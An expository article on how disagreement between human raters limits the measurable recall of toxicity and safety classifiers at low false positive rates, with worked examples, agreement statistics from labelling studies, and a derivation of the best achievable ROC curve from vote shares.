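# How disagreement between raters limits the recall of harm classifiers at low false positive rates

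## Harm classifiers, thresholds and labels from raters

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be toxic or unsafe. Websites use harm classifiers to moderate comments, and companies that run language models use them to screen users' messages and the models' replies. Developers usually train these classifiers on texts that people, known as raters or annotators, have labelled harmful or harmless, and test them on other texts labelled the same way. Raters often disagree, and their disagreement limits how much harm any classifier can catch, at least as measured against their labels. This limit matters most when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms.

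### From score to flag

The best-known classifier for comments is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, opened in 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion", and suggests that publishers use the score to give commenters feedback, speed up moderators' work or let readers filter what they see. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

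The operator of a classifier picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it as harmful. Coral, a comment system for news sites, set its threshold for Perspective scores at 0.8 by default and let each publisher change it. If a comment scored above the threshold, the software warned the commenter and offered a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, the software held it back and sent it to a moderator, who made the final decision.

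OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a classifier for developers that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, a true-or-false verdict for each, and one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is enough for a flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. It also warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold that works today may need resetting later.

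A Perspective score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the score does not match how common harm is, how severe it is, or how many raters agree, and that Jigsaw scaled it on a test set that was half toxic and half harmless text, a mix that no real comment section resembles. They also found that researchers chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting why. Two classifiers with the same threshold can therefore behave quite differently, so a fair comparison has to fix something else, usually the false positive rate.

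### Recall, false positive rate and the ROC curve

Suppose an evaluator runs a classifier over 11,000 labelled texts and, at some threshold, gets these counts:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 9,900 | 10,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of texts labelled harmful that the classifier flags (600 of 1,000, or 60%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts labelled harmless that it flags (100 of 10,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are labelled harmful (600 of 700, or about 86%). Adding more harmless texts of the same kind would leave recall and FPR roughly unchanged, because each depends on a single column of the table, but would lower precision, which depends on both.

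Accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, is about 95% here, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 91% on the same texts.

Lowering the threshold flags more harmful texts and more harmless ones, so recall and FPR rise together. Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores trace the diagonal between these points. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the plot in one number, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half.

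AUC is a poor measure of performance at the left-hand edge of the plot, where the FPR is below 1%. That strip makes up only a hundredth of the total area, so a classifier could have zero recall there and still have an AUC of 0.99. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) criticize average measures in general for the same reason, and note that deployed classifiers often have to run at an FPR below 1%. They instead tighten the threshold until the FPR is no higher than a chosen value α and report the recall at that threshold, which they write as TPR@FPR = α. Low-FPR recall is this figure for a small α, such as 1% or 0.1%.

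A classifier's default threshold can produce a high false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, as a safety classifier and had it reason in writing before each verdict. With the threshold at 0.5, it was correct about 81% of the time across nine test sets but flagged 15.3% of the harmless texts. It lost most of its recall when the threshold was set to lower that rate to 1%.

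### The arithmetic of rare harm

An FPR of 1% sounds strict. Whether it is strict enough depends on how rare harm is in the traffic.

Suppose a service receives 1 million messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, giving 1,000 harmful messages and 999,000 harmless ones. At an FPR of 1%, the classifier raises 9,990 false alarms a day. With the 60% recall from the table above, it also flags 600 of the harmful messages, so its precision is under 6%. Precision was 86% in the earlier example, with the same recall and FPR, because harmful messages made up a larger share of the total. At an FPR of 0.1%, false alarms fall to 999, so even if the classifier caught every harmful message, only about half of its flags would be correct.

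In general, if π is the share of messages that are harmful, R the recall and F the FPR, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

For at least half of all flags to be right, the false positive rate F can be at most πR/(1 − π), which is close to πR when harm is rare. If π is 0.1% and recall R is 60%, the limit is about 0.06%. If harm is ten times rarer, the limit is about ten times lower at the same recall.

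The actual share may be lower than 0.1%. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.01%, a classifier with an FPR of 1% would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones, and says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. These are early estimates, and OpenAI cautions that when cases are this rare, small changes in measurement can shift the reported numbers considerably.

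The harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator handles flagged content. In Coral's system, a commenter had to make a second attempt and perhaps wait. In a chatbot, the user may not get an answer. Some companies reduce the problem by using two classifiers in sequence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such an arrangement for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall pick out content that might matter and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. A false alarm at the first stage only uses extra computing time, so that stage can produce many of them. The false positive rate must be low at whichever stage decides to block.

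Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a figure for a deployed system built this way, which screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the first version had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. On the imaginary service above, 0.05% would mean about 500 false alarms a day. The paper behind the system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), took the measurement in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without acting on it. It counts all refusals, including any that were justified, as a share of all production queries, so the true FPR is probably a little lower than 0.05%. The subject also helps keep the rate low, because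 few people ask a chatbot anything that resembles a question about nerve agents. A classifier for insults or harassment must score far more borderline text.

Operators sometimes accept many more false alarms when a miss could be catastrophic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions rather than messages and includes justified triggers as well as mistaken ones, so it is not an FPR. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology questions at launch and pass them to a less capable model, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. As a deliberate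 safety margin, the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

### Where the labels come from

Recall is the share of texts *labelled* harmful that the classifier flags, and a false positive is a flag on a text *labelled* harmless. If the labels change, so do recall and the false positive rate, even though every score stays the same.

Labels also shape the classifier itself. In the traditional approach, as OpenAI describes it, developers write a policy, collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under that policy, and train the classifier on them. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the examples in each category have in common. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI combines real-world data stripped of identifying details, labels from experts, synthetic examples,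 and active learning for its current moderation model. In active learning, the model's uncertainty helps determine which texts people label next.

For toxic comments, researchers more often hire raters through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe the standard practice, in which several raters judge each comment and the researchers take the majority vote, hoping it recovers the one correct answer. The labels also depend heavily on the instructions raters receive. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions to raters required only one of the two. A rater could therefore label a rude comment toxic even if it would not make anyone leave.

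If five raters see a comment and three call it harmful, the majority label, which is the one more than half of them chose, is "harmful". The soft label is the fraction of raters who voted "harmful", here 0.6, and a developer can train or score a classifier on it instead of on a yes or no. Both labels depend on which raters were sampled. The vote share, p, is the share of all possible raters who would call the text harmful, and five votes give only a rough estimate of it. If p is 0.6, a new panel of five would return the majority label "harmless" about 32% of the time, even if no rater made a mistake.

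The evaluator also has to choose a reference label to score the classifier against. It might be one rater's vote, a majority vote, or a ruling under a written policy. Zhang and colleagues doubt that every comment has a single correct label, and suggest that the proportion of raters who call a comment toxic may be the likelihood that it is toxic. However, they attribute some disagreement to raters' lack of time or context rather than to sincere differences of opinion. Giving raters more time or context would reduce that disagreement.

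Researchers commonly summarise disagreement between raters with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha similarly compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales.

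Lay raters disagreed to some degree on 85% of the comments in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). Experts disagree too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

If the classifier flags the comment with a vote share of 0.6, four raters in ten will count a false alarm, and if it doesn't, the other six will count a miss. A better model cannot satisfy both groups, because the raters themselves disagree. An operator who allows one false alarm per thousand harmless texts can flag very few comments like this one. Such comments may make up a good part of what raters call harmful, so recall may be limited at that FPR.

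## How much raters disagree about harm, and what a classifier can be asked to match

Comments that split raters 60 to 40 limit recall only if there are many of them. Studies rarely report each comment's vote share. They usually report kappa or alpha, and neither can be converted directly into recall.

### Reading an agreement score

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two people labelled the same 100 comments as personal attacks or not, using a list of criteria that included vulgar insults, condescension and accusations of ignorance. They agreed on 96 comments, but their kappa was only 0.69 because attacks were rare and they would have agreed on most comments by chance. These figures are consistent with each person marking seven comments as attacks, five of them the same. If one person's labels are treated as correct and the other's as a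 classifier's output, the classifier has a recall of 71% (5 of 7) and a false positive rate of about 2% (2 of 93).

The same conversion works for any yes/no labels from interchangeable raters. Let v be the share of all votes that are "harmful". Two people voting at random at that rate would disagree on 2v(1 − v) of the texts, and a kappa of κ means that real raters disagree only (1 − κ) times as often. Half of the disagreements run in each direction, so when one rater is scored against another,

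recall = 1 − (1 − κ)(1 − v)

FPR = (1 − κ)v.

If 10% of votes are "harmful" and kappa is 0.45, one rater flags about half of what another calls harmful, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 5.5%. If kappa is 0.25, recall falls to about a third and the FPR rises to 7.5%. In both cases, a rater scored against another rater would miss a 1% FPR target.

### Agreement on comments

Some of the most widely used ratings are of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowdworkers judge each of 115,737 comments for personal attacks or harassment. Alpha was 0.45. The researchers had tested several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement, and they dropped workers who got fewer than 70% of the test questions right, so a less careful study might well have found less agreement.

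The alpha of about 0.5 that other researchers quote for Wikipedia comes from *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017), which used toxicity ratings from the same project. Ten workers rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". Alpha was 0.468 among women and 0.494 among men.

Expertise does not guarantee agreement. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) collected 541 German tweets about refugees, using hashtags that often accompany insults. Two of six researchers who knew the published definitions of hate speech judged each tweet, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.38. When 56 members of the public answered a survey about 20 tweets, alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the question and the instructions. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of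 at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

Another published figure, a kappa of 0.25 for tweets rated on a four-point toxicity scale, was made up for an example. It comes from *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a form for documenting how a dataset was labelled and fills it in for an invented project on an invented platform. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) cites the figure as a finding about 20,000 tweets.

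The real values are similar. Dutta and colleagues calculated alpha for 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments from news sites. It was 0.136 for the original raters and between 0.20 and 0.27 for three later groups who rated the same comments on a four-point scale. They also had ten people with experience of subjective labelling rate 50 comments. Alpha was 0.27 among the six with at least five years' experience and 0.40 among the four with one year. This sample is too small to conclude that experience makes raters disagree more, but experience clearly didn't bring these raters to a consensus.

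These scores depend on the choice of texts as well as on the raters. In a pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, raters agreed 90% of the time on comments that Perspective had scored below 0.1, but only 65% of the time on comments scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers then drew half of their 107,620 comments from the range between 0.5 and 0.8. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.27 for the resulting data. Raw agreement would be far higher in ordinary traffic, where most texts are plainly harmless. But raters wouldn't necessarily agree more about which texts are harmful, and recall depends on those texts.

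### Agreement on conversations with language models

The *DICES Dataset* (2023) has the densest ratings of chatbot conversations, with 123 people rating each of 350 conversations for safety. With five raters, the standard error of an observed vote share can be as high as 22 percentage points. With 123, it is at most 4.5 points, which gives a good estimate of p for each conversation. A large panel doesn't make people agree, however, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports an alpha of 0.24 for these ratings.

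Agreement is higher in some newer data. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for whether users' prompts were harmful, after reducing a four-point scale to yes or no. The researchers chose hard prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged, so raters would probably agree more on ordinary ones.

Part of the difference may be that a request is easier to judge than a reply, since someone rating a reply has to judge how much it helps as well as what the user wanted. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a test set in 13 language settings, ten raters per item decided whether it broke a written safety rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels, which a language model had generated, 88.1% of the time for simple queries and 72.6% for model responses.

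Using language models as raters reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a dataset for training and testing safety classifiers. The paper argues that people would probably disagree on more samples, since earlier studies found that models disagree with each other less than people do on such tasks.

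### Four causes, and a test for each

Zhang and colleagues sort the reasons for disagreement into differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. Dividing them slightly differently, into slips, ambiguous texts, unclear rules and different values, helps to work out what a classifier could do about disagreement.

A slip is an answer that the rater would take back. Showing the same text to the same rater again should expose slips, because the answer changes. But after a few minutes the rater may remember the first answer, and after a long gap, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a new answer may reflect a real change of belief. Wulczyn and colleagues mixed test questions with known answers into the work at a rate of 10%. This catches careless raters, but it can't measure how often careful ones slip on difficult comments, which have no known answers.

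Some texts have more than one reasonable reading. Dutta and colleagues cite a comment that congratulates someone on another great "zinger" and calls them an amusing fellow, which could be harassment or just sardonic. To test whether ambiguity caused a disagreement, researchers can show raters the surrounding conversation or ask what they think the writer meant. If the raters then converge, the ambiguity was in the text. A classifier that receives only the comment lacks the surrounding conversation, just as those raters first did, and more training will not supply it.

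Ross and colleagues tested whether an unclear rule was causing disagreement by randomly assigning 25 people in their survey to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and 31 to see no definition. The definition did not consistently improve agreement, but it did change the answers. People who saw it said Twitter should ban the tweet 33% of the time, compared with 18% for those who did not, and they almost always gave the same answer about banning a tweet as about whether it was hate speech. The raters evidently read the definition but still did not apply it in the same way. Either it was still too vague or something else caused the disagreement, and a test of one definition on 20 tweets is not enough to tell which.

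If raters disagree because their values differ, their ratings should vary consistently with background or experience, a pattern that carelessness alone is unlikely to produce. *Designing Toxic Content Classification* compared groups among 17,280 participants. Holding other traits constant, the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important, compared with people to whom it was not. People who had only witnessed toxic content were less likely to call a comment toxic (0.78 times the odds), perhaps because they had got used to it. Men and women did not differ significantly.

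These differences are substantial, but they explain less of the disagreement than their size suggests. If 30% of one group call a comment toxic, odds 1.64 times as high mean that 41% of the other group do. Two members of the first group would disagree 42% of the time, and a pair with one person from each group would disagree 46% of the time, so most of the disagreement is present within the first group alone.

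### Raters who share an identity

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct study of group differences. The researchers recruited three pools of raters in the United States: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identify as neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of the 25,500 Civil Comments texts mentioned above. The researchers chose the texts so that a third mentioned African American identity, a third mentioned LGBTQ identity, and a third mentioned neither.

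On average, the pools were very close. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The gaps were larger for some narrower labels, such as threat, where the control pool's odds of applying the label were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. But differences in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages. On about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. About 71% of those comments mentioned an identity, compared with half of the comments on which the pools' average ratings were identical.

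Some of that 12% must be due to chance, because each average rests on only five people. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. Dutta and colleagues offer a better measure, which is the agreement between raters from different pools divided by the agreement within those pools. A value of 1 would mean it makes no difference which pool the second rater comes from. The three pairs of pools scored between 0.80 and 0.84, so identity has a modest effect. The same measure was lower, at 0.57 to 0.66, between any of the three pools and the people who had first rated these comments years earlier, so hiring a new crowd changed the labels more than switching between identity groups did.

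Groups that share the same values can also disagree because they read a comment differently. One comment in the study says that Jesus told us to love our neighbour, unless the neighbour is gay. Four of five control raters called it toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ raters did, probably because they recognized it as sarcasm about religious intolerance.

### Four labels a classifier could match

Since raters differ in these ways, an evaluator has to decide whose judgement counts. The reference label could be one rater's vote, a panel's majority vote, a ruling under a written policy, or the majority view of the group that the text affects.

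Another comment in the study by Goyal and colleagues calls black students at the University of Cape Town fascists, calls one of them idiotic, and says that these "children" would not understand democracy if it threw a burning tyre around their necks. Perspective gave it 0.85, so a site using Coral's default threshold of 0.8 would flag it. Two of the five control raters and all five African American raters called it toxic.

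| Reference label | Label for this comment | How the flag counts |
|---|---|---|
| One random control rater | Harmful for two raters, harmless for three | Correct 40% of the time, otherwise a false positive |
| Majority of the five control raters | Harmless | False positive |
| Majority of the five African American raters | Harmful | Correct |
| A written policy against insulting a person or group | Harmful | Correct |

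The classifier's output is the same in every row. Each label also has its own weakness.

A single vote is the cheapest reference label and the least repeatable. A majority vote is more stable, but a panel of five can still choose the minority view, as in the earlier example of a 60–40 split. If the true split on this comment is the same, a panel of 123, as in DICES, would do so only about 1% of the time, although 40% of people would still disagree with the resulting label.

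If a classifier is to match the affected group's ratings, somebody must first decide which group that is. African Americans and South African students are different groups, and an American rater may not recognize the burning tyre as a reference to a method of killing from the apartheid years. Goyal and colleagues also leave open what to do when several specialized rater pools disagree.

When raters give their own opinion, a dissenting vote reflects what that rater thinks, but when they apply a written policy, it may be a label error that adjudication can correct. Adjudication works best if the policy describes the text itself. The comment about the students clearly breaks a rule against insults, but Jigsaw's definition of toxicity also includes whether a comment is likely to make someone leave the discussion, which raters have to guess. *BabelSafe*'s raters could see the relevant rule, but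 more than a quarter of their answers about model responses still differed from the dataset's label. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test set for several languages and regions, raters consult written standards on borderline cases, but must decide whether a response enables "material harm" in the legal and social context of their own region. They may also answer "unsure", which a yes/no reference label can't record.

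Measured recall depends on whose labels a classifier is tested against, even when the comments and the classifier stay the same. Binns and colleagues trained some classifiers on men's ratings of Wikipedia comments and others on women's, then tested each against both sets of labels. Recall was 46–47% against men's labels and 42–43% against women's, regardless of which group's ratings were used for training. Switching the test labels changed recall by about four points, while switching the training labels changed it by about one. Fewer women than men had rated each comment, so the women's labels were probably noisier, which may explain some of the gap.

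### Is agreement between raters a ceiling?

Researchers often say that a model cannot agree with raters more than raters agree with one another. Ross and colleagues, for instance, call the reliability of the labels "an upper bound on the expected performance" of a hate speech detector. If that were true, the agreement scores above would give the limit on recall.

Agreement between annotators does not set a ceiling on the performance of machine learning systems. Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for evidence that it does, with the help of a professional literature search service, and found none. They found 20 systems, in six papers, that outperformed the agreement between annotators on tasks ranging from picking out medical terms in clinical notes to detecting deception. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, recount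 this result, note that the claim of a ceiling still appears in textbook slides and highly cited papers, and use a simulation to show why it is wrong.

In the simulation, each example is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two annotators independently label it positive with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which is 50% at x = 0 and 73% at x = 1. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training examples, and a logistic regression learns from the combined labels. Both annotators then label the same 100 test examples, and Richie and colleagues compare the model with each annotator and the annotators with each other.

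Over 100 runs, the average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.67 between the model and an annotator but 0.58 between the two annotators. Kappa was about 0.35 between the model and an annotator and 0.16 between the two annotators. The kappas are better evidence because half of the labels in this simulation are positive, so a model that called everything positive would also get an F1 of 0.67, but its kappa would be zero.

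The model matches an annotator more often than another annotator does because it doesn't copy the annotators' randomness. At x = 1 it always predicts "positive", so it matches an annotator 73% of the time. Two annotators match only if both say "positive" (0.73 × 0.73) or both say "negative" (0.27 × 0.27), which adds up to 61%. In general, if a rater says "positive" with probability p, a model that always predicts the more popular answer matches a random rater with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Two raters match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is an average of p and 1 − p, weighted by those same probabilities, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

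Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They made the annotators more consistent, but had one say "positive" more readily than the other. They also let the annotators use a second variable that was hidden from the model, and in half of the tests they made the model's answers random too. The annotators' different leanings increased the model's advantage, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model had the advantage in 46 of the 54 combinations.

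The model lacked the second variable in all eight cases where it fell short. In seven of them, its answers were also random. In the eighth, its answers were not random, but the hidden variable had its largest weight and the annotators had identical leanings and were highly consistent, so they agreed based on information the model did not have. A harm classifier is in a similar position if its raters read the whole thread and it receives only the last comment. Low agreement still predicts poor performance, with a correlation of 0.48 across runs of the basic simulation, which may be why so many people treat agreement as a ceiling on performance.

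Wulczyn and colleagues had already run a comparable test on a real harm classifier. They collected 20 labels for each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments, used the majority of ten as the reference, and measured how well the other raters' labels predicted it. One rater reached an AUC of 0.885, the average of three raters 0.955, five 0.971 and ten 0.985. Their model, a simple logistic regression on short strings of characters, reached 0.972, about the same as the average of five raters. The comparison slightly favours the model, because a single rater can only answer yes or no while the model gives a graded score. AUC is also a poor guide to performance at low false positive rates. At the threshold the researchers chose for analysing Wikipedia, the model had a recall of 63% at an FPR of 0.34%, but they give no corresponding figure for the raters.

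There is still a limit, and it depends on the reference label. If the label is the majority vote of a very large panel, a model that predicted every vote share p exactly would make no mistakes, because the label is "harmful" whenever p is above one half. Against one rater's vote, the same model must sometimes be wrong. At x = 1 in the simulation, 27% of votes go the other way, and the example gives no way to predict which ones. Across all values of x, predicting p exactly would give a kappa of about 0.35. The fitted model achieved about the same kappa, more than double the agreement between the annotators, and had almost no room to improve.

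The limit is much stricter at a low false positive rate. To keep the FPR at 1% against one annotator's votes, even a model that predicted p perfectly could flag only the examples with x above about 1.7, which annotators call positive at least 85% of the time. It would catch about 8% of the positives. Recall could be far higher for a real harm classifier, because the simulated annotators are unusually erratic and real traffic contains many texts that almost nobody would call harmful. Recall depends on how the vote shares are spread across the texts, which a single agreement score doesn't measure.

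## The highest recall possible when raters disagree

Suppose an evaluator picks one rater at random for each text and uses that person's vote as the reference label. The text contains no information about which rater the evaluator will pick, so a classifier can learn nothing more about the label from it than the vote share, p. The recall limit is therefore the recall of a classifier that is given the exact value of p for every text and flags the best possible selection of texts. This limit is an average over many votes, so a classifier may exceed it by chance on a small test set.

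If raters see context that the classifier lacks, p has to be an average over the contexts in which the text might appear. This averaging can lower the limit but never raise it.

### The best order in which to flag texts

Flagging a text with vote share p catches a harmful vote with probability p and raises a false alarm with probability 1 − p. Flagging texts with that vote share therefore catches an average of p/(1 − p) harmful votes per false alarm. This ratio is 19 at a vote share of 0.95, 1.5 at 0.6 and 0.25 at 0.2. Because the ratio rises with p, the classifier with the highest recall under a cap on the false positive rate (FPR) starts with the texts that have the highest vote shares and works down until it reaches the cap.

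This rule is a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces to a 1933 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. According to the lemma, the test with the highest recall at a given FPR flags everything whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. The likelihood ratio here is how many times more common a text is among those labelled harmful than among those labelled harmless. By Bayes' rule it equals

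p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v,

where v is again the share of all votes that are "harmful". The second factor is the same for every text, so ranking texts by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by vote share. The classifier doesn't have to output p itself. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, any score that puts the texts in the same order leads to the same decisions.

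To prove this, let t be the vote share at which the allowance runs out, and let λ = t/(1 − t). Define the net value of flagging a text with vote share p as p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when p is above t, negative when it is below t and zero at t. The total net value of a classifier's flags equals the harmful votes it catches minus λ times its false alarms. This total is highest when the classifier flags everything above t and nothing below it, so no other classifier can catch more harmful votes without raising more false alarms.

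The same argument can be made geometrically. The likelihood ratio is the slope of the ROC curve, and, as the physics paper *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016) explains, the best curve has its steepest segments first.

Flagging every text with p at or above t gives

recall = E[p; p ≥ t] / E[p]

FPR = E[1 − p; p ≥ t] / E[1 − p],

where E[p; p ≥ t] is the average of p over all texts, with texts below t counted as zero. Feng, Hong and Nekipelov (2024), in *Statistical Inference of Optimal Allocations I*, obtain the same curve as a special case of a general problem, in which a decision-maker maximizes a benefit while keeping a cost under a cap.

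These formulas use vote shares but no labels. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) uses the equivalent calculation in medicine to derive the ROC curve a model should produce if its predicted risks are right, using only those risks. One of its examples has the same probabilities as the basic simulation by Richie and colleagues and an AUC of 0.74. Halving the spread of x, so that more cases fell near 50–50, lowered the AUC to 0.64, although the predicted risks were still exactly right.

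Setting t to 0.5 gives the classifier that makes the fewest errors overall. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2024), in *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier*, derive this classifier's false positive rate from soft labels, using the second formula with t = 0.5. But this classifier is only one point on the curve, and an operator with a strict FPR target may need a much higher threshold.

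### A worked example

The table below divides 100,000 invented texts into four groups. All texts in a group have the same vote share. The last two columns show the expected votes if one random rater judges each text.

| Texts | Vote share p | Harmful votes | Harmless votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 475 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 600 | 400 |
| 3,500 | 0.2 | 700 | 2,800 |
| 95,000 | 0.002 | 190 | 94,810 |
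| 100,000 | | 1,965 | 98,035 |

Raters disagree here about as often as they do in real data. Kappa is 0.47, close to the alphas of 0.45 to 0.49 for Wikipedia comments.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the classifier may raise 98 false alarms (0.1% of 98,035). It first flags all 500 texts with a vote share of 0.95, which catches 475 harmful votes and raises 25 false alarms, leaving 73. Flagging all 1,000 texts with a vote share of 0.6 would raise 400 false alarms, so the classifier flags only 73/400 of them (about 18%, or 183 texts), chosen at random, and catches another 110 harmful votes. In total, it catches 585 of the 1,965 harmful votes, a recall of 30%.

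An FPR of 1% allows 980 false alarms. Flagging both of the top groups catches 1,075 harmful votes and produces 425 false alarms. That leaves 555 false alarms, enough to flag about 20% of the texts with a vote share of 0.2, which catches another 139 harmful votes. The total is then 1,214 harmful votes, a recall of 62%.

Flagging at random has the same expected result as any other way of choosing among texts with the same vote share that ignores the actual votes. Flagging a growing part of such a group traces a straight line on the ROC curve, from the point where the classifier flags none of the group to the point where it flags all of it. In real data vote shares vary more finely, so the classifier would rarely need to choose at random.

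At a 1% false positive rate, the best classifier misses 751 harmful votes. Of these, 561 are on texts that four people in five consider harmless, and the other 190 are on texts that 499 in 500 consider harmless. To catch even half of those 190, the classifier would have to flag half of the ordinary traffic.

A human rater would do worse than the best possible classifier. By the formulas in the previous section, one rater scored against another has a recall of 48% at an FPR of 1.03%. The best possible classifier reaches 62% at the same FPR. Feng and colleagues propose comparing people with models by testing whether a person's recall and FPR fall above or below the model's ROC curve. In this example, a classifier could beat the typical rater by 14 percentage points and still miss 38% of the harmful votes, and no classifier could do better at that FPR.

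### Why AUC hides the limit

The best possible AUC in this example is 0.94, which most people would consider excellent. When the classifier flags the top three groups, its recall is 90% and its FPR is 3.3%. From there the ROC curve is almost flat to the top right corner, and the area under that stretch makes up nearly all of the AUC.

Even perfect recall at every FPR below 1% would raise the AUC by only 0.005. The AUC is high mostly because the 95,000 ordinary texts are easy to rank below the rest.

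A low AUC doesn't show that a model has made mistakes. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) simulated medical risk scores that were exactly right, so that 25% of patients with a score of 25% had the event, and varied only how the risks were distributed. The AUC was 0.67 when risks followed a normal distribution, 0.83 when they were evenly spread between 0 and 100%, and 0.93 when most were close to 0 or 100%.

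AUC also causes a problem when researchers use it to calculate the limit itself. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) takes an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority label and scores it against individual raters. The paper describes the oracle's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve. This is correct for accuracy but not for AUC or low-FPR recall, because the oracle answers only yes or no and so treats a 95–5 split the same as a 60–40 split.

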